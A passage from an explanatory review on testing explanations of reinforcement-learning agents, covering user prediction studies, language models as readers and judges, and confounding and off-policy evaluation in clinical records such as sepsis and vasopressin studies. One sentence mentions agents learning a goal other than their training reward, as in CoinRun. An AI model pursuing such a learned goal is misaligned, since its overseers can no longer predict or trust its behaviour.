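- **Saliency map:** a picture from SARFA, one of the methods in the Atari comparison, showing which parts of the screen most influenced the next action.

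Each kind received 400 answers. The table counts an answer as confident if the participant chose "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar example | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
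| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would give a score of 25%. People would probably score about the same without an explanation, because the same 20 positions appeared with all four agents, so the position alone gave no clue. With 400 answers, any score from about 21% to 29% is compatible with guessing, and the scores for next-action sentences and saliency maps both fall in that range. Yet participants felt confident in about half of the answers they gave with these explanations.

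Ranking the explanations by participants' ratings instead of prediction accuracy would have given a different order. Participants felt that they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, but their predictions were correct only about half as often with the sentences. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, although these ranked second for accuracy.

The averages also include an easy case. Only the fourth agent expects negative rewards, so the sign of a forecast is enough to identify it. Participants recognised that agent 50.5% of the time and the others about 30% of the time. If the forecasts had the right sign, a reader who used only the sign would always recognise the fourth agent, guess among the other three, and score 50% overall. Participants scored 34.9%, so they seem to have missed much of the information in the forecasts.

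With the next-action sentences, participants recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers across all agents, and someone choosing it that often at random would be right about the surviving agent 36% of the time.

The videos clearly helped, but they show behaviour without explaining it. Someone who watches an agent chase ghosts can infer that catching them is its goal without learning why it turned left at a given moment. The study also treats the training reward as the agent's true goal. But an agent may learn a different goal, as the CoinRun agents did. An accurate explanation would then lead readers to an answer the researchers count as wrong.

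### What readers can predict without an explanation

Researchers usually have to measure how well people predict without help. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) did this with 81 people and an agent that had to reach a green square without touching dangerous objects. Participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down and then saw the answer. The researchers rigged the first round by deciding which objects were dangerous only after each participant had chosen, so that everyone started with a wrong prediction. They scored the next two rounds.

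One group of 21 people read explanations of the agent's choices. One explanation was that going up felt safer because going down would take the agent near dangerous blue obstacles. In this group, 18 people (86%) got both predictions right, compared with 11 of the 20 people (55%) who saw only the answers. Two other groups saw the agent's value estimates. Of those who saw them as a coloured map, 63% got both predictions right, as did 67% of those who saw an average for each route. The explanation group's advantage over these two groups was not statistically significant.

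Random guessing would get both answers right 25% of the time. People without an explanation did more than twice as well, presumably because they learned from watching the agent. People with explanations scored 31 percentage points higher than that group and 61 points higher than chance, so the gain from the explanations is 31 points. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about 4 to 57 points.

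Even this gain may have little to do with the agent's reasoning. The explanations named the dangerous objects, and anyone who knows them can predict any competent agent, so a note from the grid's designer might have worked just as well. The explanations came from separate networks, trained alongside the agent to estimate the influence of each source of reward or penalty. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined these estimates to predict the agent's actions, the predictions were right 72% of the time, or 76% with an extra classifier. Accuracy was above 90% where the estimated influence was strongest.

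A baseline group should therefore have everything except the explanation, including the same situations and opportunity to watch the agent. Its score must leave room for improvement, and the gain from the explanation must exceed chance variation. A second group could read an equally fluent explanation of a different agent in the same environment. If those readers do just as well, the benefit comes from general facts about the environment.

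Researchers should also check how accurate a trivial rule would be. Xiong and colleagues' Flappy Bird agent usually does nothing, so someone who always predicted "do nothing" would be right about 91% of the time.

### False explanations that predict well

A false explanation can still beat a good baseline. Suppose a vehicle brakes whenever the brake lights of the car ahead are on, but the explanation given is that it brakes whenever the gap is under ten metres. In a log of 1,000 moments, the vehicle brakes 200 times and the two rules disagree 30 times. A reader using the false explanation would predict 970 actions correctly, compared with 800 for a reader who always predicted "no braking".

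All 30 mistakes occur when the two rules disagree, and one of those cases is a stationary car with no lights on. A reader who trusted the explanation would expect the agent to stop, so the explanation would be wrong where the risk was highest. Testing on a larger sample of ordinary traffic wouldn't change the explanation's score much. The test has to include situations where the explanation and a plausible alternative predict different actions, which researchers can often create by editing a simulator's state.

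### True explanations that readers can't use

Readers can also fail with explanations that are true by construction. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) studied a reward function learned from expert demonstrations of rescuing people and fighting a fire in a simulated building. Each explanation shows a stretch of behaviour, an alternative that starts from the same state, and the average reward the function gives each. Both rewards are correct because they come directly from the function.

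A small neural network stood in for a human reader. It learned from 800 of these pairs, using 46 hand-made features such as the time spent using an item, and then predicted the rewards for unseen behaviour. The correlation between its predictions and the true rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the examples may have been too few or covered too few situations, or that the features may have lost information. They also found the reward function noisy. The explanations could still be correct despite these problems.

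Pairs chosen at random led to a much lower correlation, so the choice of examples mattered. However, Wehner and colleagues chose the settings for their own methods by trying 30 combinations and keeping the one that taught such networks best. The study included no human readers, and what suits a network may not suit a person. For example, giving more weight to short examples hardly helped the network, but it might help people, who can compare only a few differences at once.

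Researchers can check whether a low score is due to the reader or the explanation by giving the same reader a correct account written by someone who knows the answer, as Rachum and colleagues plan to do in their benchmark. If the reader also fails with the correct account, the low score is only weak evidence against the explanation.

### A language model as the reader

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make the predictions because recruiting people takes time. Its benchmark has 41 scenarios in the survival game Crafter. Each scenario combines a game state, a question and one of three agents. One agent was trained to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. A question may ask why the agent acted as it did, what it would do if something changed, when it would take a certain action, or what it plans to do.

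The scoring works as follows:

1. The language model reads the state, the question and the explanation, and picks out claims about the agent's behaviour.
2. It writes five tests. Each consists of a claim, an edit to the state, and the action the agent should take after the edit if the claim is true.
3. A program makes the edits and runs the agent's policy on each edited state.
4. The score is the share of the five predicted actions that match the policy's actions.

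The answers to the language model's questions come from the policy. The explanations also come from language models, most of which have access to tools such as SHAP. The proposed method, FAX, adds a verification stage that splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests each doubtful one with up to three queries to the policy. For example, if the draft claims that the agent is trying to get iron, FAX can query the policy on the same scene with the iron removed. It then deletes or rewrites the claims that fail.

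In the table, faithfulness is the share of correct predictions. The other two scores are a language model's ratings of the text, from 0 to 1.

| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no set procedure | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
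| Set procedure, no verification | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Set procedure, then general reflection | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In general reflection, the language model reconsidered its draft without testing any claims. When Kim and colleagues compared FAX with general reflection on identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28), while reflection made no difference. This is good evidence that querying the policy, rather than rewriting the draft, caused the gain. However, they didn't test an agent that made as many queries without aiming them at particular claims.

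The comparison still favours FAX, because FAX and the benchmark both check claims by editing states and running the policy. An explanation might report only that the agent moves left when it has no wood. This is true and makes correct predictions easy, but it explains little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that modest claims may lead to easier tests, since each explanation generates its own. They suggest adding a fixed set of states for all explanations. Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

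The benchmark also has no baseline in which the reader predicts without an explanation. The closest substitute is the language model without tools, which scored 0.14 from general knowledge. A stricter baseline would show the reader the same edited states but hide the explanation. Another baseline would always predict that the agent keeps its original action, which would score well if most edits did not change the action.

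The choice of evaluator changes the scores considerably. With a smaller language model as the evaluator, FAX's score fell from 0.46 to 0.28 and the score of the language model without tools fell from 0.14 to 0.06, but FAX still ranked first.

### Turning the text into rules

Terra and colleagues replaced the human reader with a program. Their method summarises a log of at least 10,000 steps in sentences of the form "I do this when speed is low and position is high". The program converts each condition into a rule, weighted by how often the agent took that action when the condition held. If several rules apply, the program chooses the action with the largest total weight, and if none applies, it uses the nearest condition. The researchers then measured how often the rules matched the logged actions and how well the rules performed when used to control the environment.

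Rules can match most of an agent's actions and still earn little reward. On Cart Pole, the rules matched 73% of the agent's actions on average but earned only about 17% of the highest reward recorded on that task. Terra and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in a few critical states. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, rules that matched about 92% of actions could finish the task in some episodes.

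Rules can do well at the task without describing the agent accurately. In a simulation of mobile-phone antennas, rules that matched 70% of the agent's actions earned a reward of 10.88, close to the agent's 11.08. Another set matched 80% of its actions but earned 10.10. Someone choosing between the two sets by reward would pick the one that matched the agent less often.

The match rate also has problems. The researchers scored the rules on the same log they used to produce them, and common actions can dominate the result. One set of rules for Mountain Car matched 88% of all actions, but only 63% when each type of action counted equally. The rules also contain exact thresholds and weights. A person who reads only that the speed must be "low" has less information, so the text may be a worse guide to the agent's actions than the rules.

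### Explaining from evidence or from memory

A language model may know a familiar environment well enough to explain an agent without examining it. Kim and colleagues found signs of this in three well-known data sets on diabetes, reoffending and credit. The task was to predict whether an edit would raise or lower the probability that a classifier gave. A random explanation would score about 0.5. A language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74, higher than every other method, including FAX at 0.70.

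The researchers then removed the most important feature from each classifier (glucose, the number of earlier crimes and the size of the loan) and retrained it. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers. The score of the language model without access fell to 0.60 in the paper's tables, or 0.68 in its text. That model had apparently been describing common beliefs about diabetes and crime, which the original classifiers had also learned. An explanation can therefore pass a test of direction without using any information from the model it is meant to explain.

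Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues presented a similar test with agents in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, at a workshop in August 2026. They gave GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 the final steps of 44 failed runs of Lunar Lander and asked why the agent had failed. They then disguised the game by removing its name and reversing the description of each state. Correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2, while their other scores stayed about the same or rose. DeepSeek-R1 improved on every score.

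The drop is consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relying partly on memory. But removing the name also removed useful context, since it is hard to explain a failed landing without knowing that the craft was supposed to land. The disguise was also thin, and Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suspect that it did not fully suppress what the models already knew. A better test would change the physics, for instance by swapping the effects of the left and right engines, so that an explanation from memory would contradict one based on the recorded steps.

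### Why a language model's approval is weak evidence

GPT-5 also graded the explanations in that study, including its own, and language models sometimes favour their own output. One of the researchers read all the graded explanations and found the judge mostly reliable. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) more formally compared a vote by three language models with experts' scores for explanations of a Lunar Lander agent. The vote matched the experts' score exactly in 76% of cases for soundness and 72% for fidelity. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 0.77.

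Agreement with experts is useful only if the experts are measuring the right thing. This study measured an explanation's fidelity by whether it mentioned the features that integrated gradients ranked highest. The models that wrote the explanations had received those rankings in their instructions, so they could get a full score by repeating the rankings, even if the rankings were wrong.

Soundness required an explanation to fit the agent's intended goal. For example, under the scoring guide, the statement that the agent pushes left to move away from the landing pad gets zero. If a badly trained agent did steer away from the pad, the true explanation would get zero and a false but sensible one could get full marks.

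A judge that reads only the text, with no access to the policy, can't detect this. It compares the explanation with its own expectations, which may be the same ones the explaining model used. In the Crafter benchmark, the unverified explanations scored slightly higher for fluency than those from FAX, 0.99 against 0.97, although far fewer of their predictions came true. Kim and colleagues had told the judge to ignore factual accuracy when it rated informativeness, so its high ratings were not mistakes, but they are no evidence that the explanations were true. A language model's prediction is much better evidence than its approval if someone runs the policy to check the prediction. Even approval from a model that knows the environment may be weak evidence on questions of risk, because the models Gross and Spieker tested showed no clear ability to tell which of two states was safer.

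### Asking readers about risk

None of these studies asked readers to predict how an agent's risk of failure would change. Researchers could test this by showing readers an explanation and two states, then asking which state the agent is more likely to fail from. They could find the correct answer with repeated simulation or a model checker.

People can sometimes predict an agent's behavior from common sense alone, which makes it harder to detect whether an explanation helps. Most people would expect a walking robot to be in more danger when it leans further forward, with or without an explanation. If readers got 80% of such questions right without an explanation and 85% with one, a study would need about 900 independent answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the questions were harder, and readers got 50% right without an explanation and 70% with one, about 90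 answers per group would be enough.

Researchers can produce such questions by using two agents whose risk changes in opposite directions between the same two states, as it did for the best treatment policy and the agent that always chose treatment B. Readers who know nothing about the agents must give the same answer for both, so they will be right exactly half the time. Davoodi and Komeili's method ignores the policy, so it would also be right half the time.

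## What can be checked when only past records exist?

So far, researchers have been able to find out which of two states is more dangerous by running a simulator or solving a model. In intensive care they usually have neither, and trying a risky treatment on patients to see what happens would be unethical. They have only records of what doctors did and how patients fared, and doctors choose treatments partly based on how ill each patient is.

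Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 50% to 40% among severe patients and from 10% to 5% among mild ones. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe patients and 20 of 100 mild ones:

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The drug helps both groups, but patients who received it died at a higher rate because most of them were severely ill. An explanation fitted to the pooled records would therefore show the drug raising the risk of death by 15 percentage points. This matches the records but gets the direction of the drug's effect wrong, since treating all 200 patients would lower deaths from 30% to 22.5%.

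Severity is a confounder here because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. If the records include it, analysts can compare treated and untreated patients of the same severity. If they don't, analysts have only the bottom row, which a harmful drug given at random could also produce. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, and a simulator trained on them would reproduce the extra deaths among treated patients. *Medical world models* (2026) notes more generally that an inaccurate learned simulator can amplify bias.

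### Calibration on held-out patients

A risk estimate is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk die. Checking calibration on patients who were not used to fit the model can reveal that it has merely memorised its data. Davoodi and Komeili's sepsis experiment did not include this check. But a model that assigns a 33% risk to treated patients and 18% to untreated ones would pass the check on new patients, however many there were, as long as the same doctors treated them in the same way. If the hospital then gave everyone the drug, the model would predict that 33% of patients would die, when 22.5% would.

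*DeepEN* (2025), which describes an agent for tube feeding in critical care, relies on a calibration curve that the records can only partly test. The method fits the curve to relate estimated values to the mortality observed under doctors' decisions, then uses it to estimate mortality under other policies. The curve may be accurate for the doctors' decisions, but the records contain no patients treated under the other policies.

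A looser check is whether an agent's values are related to outcomes at all. In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, an agent's values on a test set of 15,835 operations were lower in those followed by kidney injury. However, low values and kidney injury can accompany either a difficult operation or a bad treatment, so this check can't distinguish between the two.

### Medical dead-ends

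The 2021 work on medical dead-ends by Fatemi and colleagues is an early example of moving from a world with known answers to patient records. Their toy world, Life-Gate, is a grid with exits that stand for life and death. An agent that enters the dead-end zone will reach a death exit after a random number of steps, whatever it does. For each state, Fatemi and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable probability of death, with its sign reversed, and the highest achievable probability of recovery. Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 identified the dead-end zone with only a few errors, and anyone could confirm this from the map.

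Fatemi and colleagues then trained neural networks to estimate the same two quantities from the records of 19,611 sepsis patients, 1,881 of whom died. The records had 44 measurements at four-hour intervals, and there were 25 possible treatments. For these data they set the thresholds at −0.25 and 0.75, because these values best separated patients who died from those who survived. A flag therefore marked a state that tended to precede death, whereas on the grid it had marked a state from which no action could save the agent.

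The flag worked well as a warning of danger. It stayed on for more than eight hours in 32.6% of the test patients who died and in 0.5% of those who survived. The claims about treatment have less support. The method classified more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died as harmful, and Fatemi and colleagues suggest that better treatments were available. But the estimates for those alternatives came from the same networks, and nobody observed how the patients would have fared with them.

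To check whether the patients who died had been different all along, the researchers compared 77 survivors with 74 non-survivors around the time of the first flag. Before the flag, the two groups had similar estimated values and organ-failure scores. This rules out a large earlier difference in those measures, but the groups could still have differed in something the records omit.

Another difficulty is that the definition of death includes patients whose doctors had disconnected life support and patients who had asked for treatment to stop. If doctors withdraw treatment when they consider a case hopeless, a network can learn to predict the doctors' judgement, and its flags will precede death even where another treatment might have worked. Fatemi and colleagues interpreted notes about a move to "comfort measures only" as confirmation of dead-ends, but such notes would be equally consistent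 with a network that had learned to predict doctors' judgement.

Killian and colleagues tested their version, which is based on worst outcomes, in the same way. In 10,000 runs of Life-Gate, it raised the alarm an average of three steps earlier, before the agent entered the known dead-end zone. They then tested it on the records of 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the same hospital database. On a measure of how well a score separates two groups (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), the result rose from 0.66 to 0.79. The new method combined worst-case estimates with a penalty on optimistic ones, and either change alone gave about 0.77.

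That measure compares patients who died with patients who lived, because the hospital records do not label which patients were beyond rescue. The earlier warnings are also hard to interpret, because patients who survived were flagged earlier by a similar margin. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments.

### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform using data produced by another. The most direct form, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy but was unusual for the doctors:

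$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\mu$ is the doctors' policy, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are patient $i$'s state and treatment at step $t$. Suppose the new policy gives everyone the drug. A treated severe patient gets a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$, a treated mild patient gets $1/0.2 = 5$, and untreated patients get zero. The estimated death rate is $(32 \times 1.25 + 1 \times 5)/200$, or 22.5%, which is correct. Reweighting removes the bias only if the records contain the doctors' reasons for their treatment choices. If severity is missing from the records, the doctors seem to treat half of all patients at random, so every treated patient gets a weight of 2 and the estimate is 33%.

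Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision. In the example, the 100 treated patients have an effective sample size of 64. Over a long stay, the weights multiply across intervals. If doctors choose the policy's treatment 80% of the time, only 1.8% of patients will have received it in all of the first 18 four-hour intervals.

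*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports extremely small effective sample sizes among 500 held-out patients: about 2 for two language-model policies and 1.0 for a neural network. For the neural network, one patient carried 499.9 of the total weight of 500. The paper therefore does not call its estimates treatment effects or changes in mortality.

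In *Smart Imitator*, the best policy has an estimated sepsis mortality of 11.87% (±0.01 points), against 21.36% for the doctors. The policy's effective sample size was 860, compared with 37,915 for the doctors, and even 860 independent patients would give a standard error of about 1.1 points, far larger than the reported margin. The study's two measures also conflict for one of the comparison policies, which had a much lower estimated reward than the doctors (3.47 against 9.40) but also a lower estimated mortality (14.76%).

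Another form, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a model to predict the reward a given policy would earn. It avoids extreme weights but has to extrapolate to treatments that doctors seldom gave. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used it on data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients to evaluate an agent that chose drugs to prevent blood clots. The agent's own value estimates were 5 to 131 times larger than those from fitted Q-evaluation.

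The agent seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0069, or by 0.0101 ($p = 0.0002$) after Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration. Rhee then used another model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition on admission, and subtracted that prediction from the patient's reward. The gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The reward had partly measured how ill patients were at the start, a problem Rhee calls reward-embedded confounding.

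This check is sound because a patient's prognosis on admission is the same whichever policy follows, so subtracting it should leave a real difference between policies unchanged. But the new reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which could account for some of the fall. A second comparison, based on disability after one year, avoids this problem because the subtraction was the only change to the final reward. In that comparison, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. The original estimate was therefore unreliable, although this doesn't prove that no better policy exists.

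### Treatments that doctors rarely gave

Past records put some limits on a drug's effect, however strong the confounding. In the pooled drug records, 33 of the 100 treated patients died, and nobody knows how the other 100 would have fared with the drug. The death rate could have been between 16.5% and 66.5% if everyone had received the drug, and between 9% and 59% if nobody had. Without further assumptions, the drug might lower mortality by up to 42.5 percentage points or raise it by up to 57.5.

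In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) apply similar reasoning to *ICU-Sepsis*, the model of sepsis treatment built from patient records. Its default assumption is that rare treatments work like the average of the common ones, and under it random treatment has a survival rate of 0.78. Under another assumption the software offers, that every rare treatment kills the patient, the rate is 0.01. Gross's exact survival figures for sepsis policies depend on the default assumption.

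Alif and colleagues prove that the second assumption gives a lower limit on survival. If $J_{\text{death}}$ is survival under that assumption and $p_\pi$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ ever uses a rare treatment, the true value $J$ satisfies

$$J_{\text{death}}(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi) \;\le\; J_{\text{death}}(\pi) + p_\pi.$$

The range for the doctors' own policy is 0.416 to 0.892. One policy is certain to be better than another only if its lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit. Among comparisons in which rare treatments matter, 6.6% met this standard. The share rises to 46.3% if rare treatments are assumed to be no better than the average of the common ones. However, half of the comparisons that need this assumption no longer meet the standard if rare treatments have as little as 9% of the largest possible hidden benefit.

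These limits assume that the probabilities for common treatments are exact. Alif and colleagues used a sepsis simulator with known answers. None of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong when they used the true probabilities, but 10.6% were wrong when they estimated the probabilities from simulated records.

### Negative controls and unmeasured causes

A negative control is a test for an effect that cannot exist. In the drug example, an analyst could test whether the drug "affects" organ function on the day before treatment. Treated patients would look worse, because 80% of them were severely ill, compared with 20% of the untreated. The drug can't have caused that difference, so the comparison must be biased.

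*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), one of the most thoroughly checked clinical studies of this kind, used such controls. The researchers trained an agent on 3,608 patients to decide when to add vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, to the standard treatment for septic shock. In 10,217 patients from other hospitals, the agent's rule would have started vasopressin in 87%, while doctors started it in 31%. Patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

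Their first negative control was whether deaths fell in odd or even time blocks, and following the rule had no clear association with this (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This is weak reassurance because severity affects whether a patient dies but not whether the death falls in an odd or even block, so the test could miss even strong confounding by severity.

The second control replaced the agent's rule with an arbitrary one, starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock. Matching this rule also showed no clear association with mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30), so matching just any rule isn't associated with better survival. However, if early vasopressin saves lives, as the main result suggests, the arbitrary rule might have been expected to show some benefit.

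Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain a result. The E-value answers this for a risk ratio $RR$ above 1 (a ratio below 1 is inverted first):

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

An unrecorded factor linked to both following the vasopressin rule and survival by a ratio of 1.46 could explain the whole association between the two. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), an appraisal of the study for clinicians, lists candidates that the model did not capture, including the choice of antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection.

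A high E-value isn't necessarily reassuring. In the pooled drug records the risk ratio is 33/18, or 1.83, which gives an E-value of 3.07. But severe illness is four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and it multiplies the death rate by five to eight, which is enough to reverse the result. An E-value is useful only to someone who knows how strong the missing causes could be.

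Rhee's apparent gain of 0.0101 disappeared despite an E-value of 18.37. Rhee says this is because E-values don't address bias carried by the reward. Another weakness is that Rhee converted the gain to a risk ratio by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential, so the E-value reflects how clearly the gain differs from zero, not how large it is. The gain was about 6% of the smallest difference that matters to patients.

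### Known effects inserted into real records

Researchers can also keep real patients' measurements and simulate the outcomes with an effect they have chosen. This preserves the correlations and gaps in the real data while making the true effect known. Rhee used partly synthetic data to test whether subtracting prognosis also removes real benefit, and the results suggested that 24% to 26% of the benefit is lost. Allowing for a 27% loss raises one of the corrected gains from 0.0033 to 0.0045, which is still very small.

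To test whether an explanation gets the direction of risk right, a researcher could simulate patients whose risk of death rises as blood pressure falls, and include a second measurement that closely tracks blood pressure but has no effect on death. The researcher could then check the sign and size the explanation gives to each measurement. A correct result would be evidence only about the kinds of confounding included in the simulation, so some versions should include a cause that is missing from the data given to the method.

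Alif and colleagues similarly left the patients' diabetes status out of the records from their sepsis simulator. Of the certified comparisons, 43.7% were wrong, compared with 7.5% when the records were complete. When they also hid blood glucose, only 9.8% were wrong, so the error rate doesn't always rise as more information is missing.

### Other hospitals and trials

Repeating the analysis at another hospital can refute a result that arose by chance or from one hospital's habits, but it is less useful against confounding that the hospitals share. A second hospital that gave the drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones would again find death rates of 33% with the drug and 18% without it. A hospital that treated half of each group would find 22.5% with the drug and 30% without it, which would expose the error. Replication is therefore most informative at hospitals whose doctors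 make different treatment choices.

The vasopressin result had the same direction in all three outside data sets, although practice varied between them. It was more sensitive to changes in the analysis. In the largest outside data set, the odds ratio moved to 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01) when Kalimouttou and colleagues added features of the hospital and ward. The result also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour time intervals or weighted the parts of the reward equally.

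*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines replication with target trial emulation, in which analysts specify the trial they would have liked to run, then select and compare recorded patients to match it. This prevents some design errors, but doctors still chose the treatments rather than assigning them at random.

Only randomisation removes the link between severity and treatment. Murray and colleagues compare the vasopressin rule with pooled trials of vasopressin and related drugs, which found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). They consider the rule's projected benefit larger than would be expected from these trials. The trials tested the drugs, not this way of timing them, so they don't refute the rule. A trial that assigned patients to the rule or to usual care would test it directly.

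Even a perfect trial measures only an average effect, while a local explanation usually concerns one patient. Suppose a trial confirms that the drug lowers deaths among severe patients from 50% to 40%. The drug might save 10% of them and harm nobody, or save 50% and kill 40%. Both possibilities fit the trial results exactly, because no patient is observed both with and without the drug.

### Wording the claims

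Kalimouttou and colleagues used SHAP to find which features most influenced their rule. The top four were the time since shock began, the organ-failure score, the dose of the first drug and the blood lactate level. Anyone with the rule can test a claim about its behaviour without experimenting on patients, by changing the lactate value and seeing what the rule recommends. The study used negative controls and outside hospitals to test the rule's association with survival, not to test this explanation. The ranking also gives no evidence that lowering a patient's lactate would reduce the risk of death.

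The wording should match what the evidence could have refuted:

| Tempting claim | What could refute it | Wording that records can support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent relies on lactate | Querying the agent | "The agent recommends the drug more often when we raise lactate and hold its other inputs fixed" |
| This patient has a 20% risk of death | Outcomes of held-out patients | "About 20% of similar patients died under the care they received" |
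| This policy would save lives | A randomised trial | "Estimated mortality is lower if the records include every important reason for treatment" |
| Lowering this measurement would reduce risk | A trial of a specific way to lower it | "Patients with lower values died less often" |
| Death was unavoidable | Survival of a patient in the same state | "Few similar patients survived, whatever treatment they received" |

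The claim about lowering a measurement is untested, and it is also incomplete because a direction of risk over patient features doesn't specify how doctors would lower the measurement. They might lower a heart rate with fluids, pain relief or a drug that acts on the heart, and these could have different effects on survival.

Kalimouttou and colleagues wrote that their rule "was associated with reduced mortality". CHEST Physician reported this as cause and effect under the headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*. "Associated with" is accurate, but readers easily overlook it. Naming the missing information, such as when patients received antibiotics, shows a doctor what might be wrong with the result.
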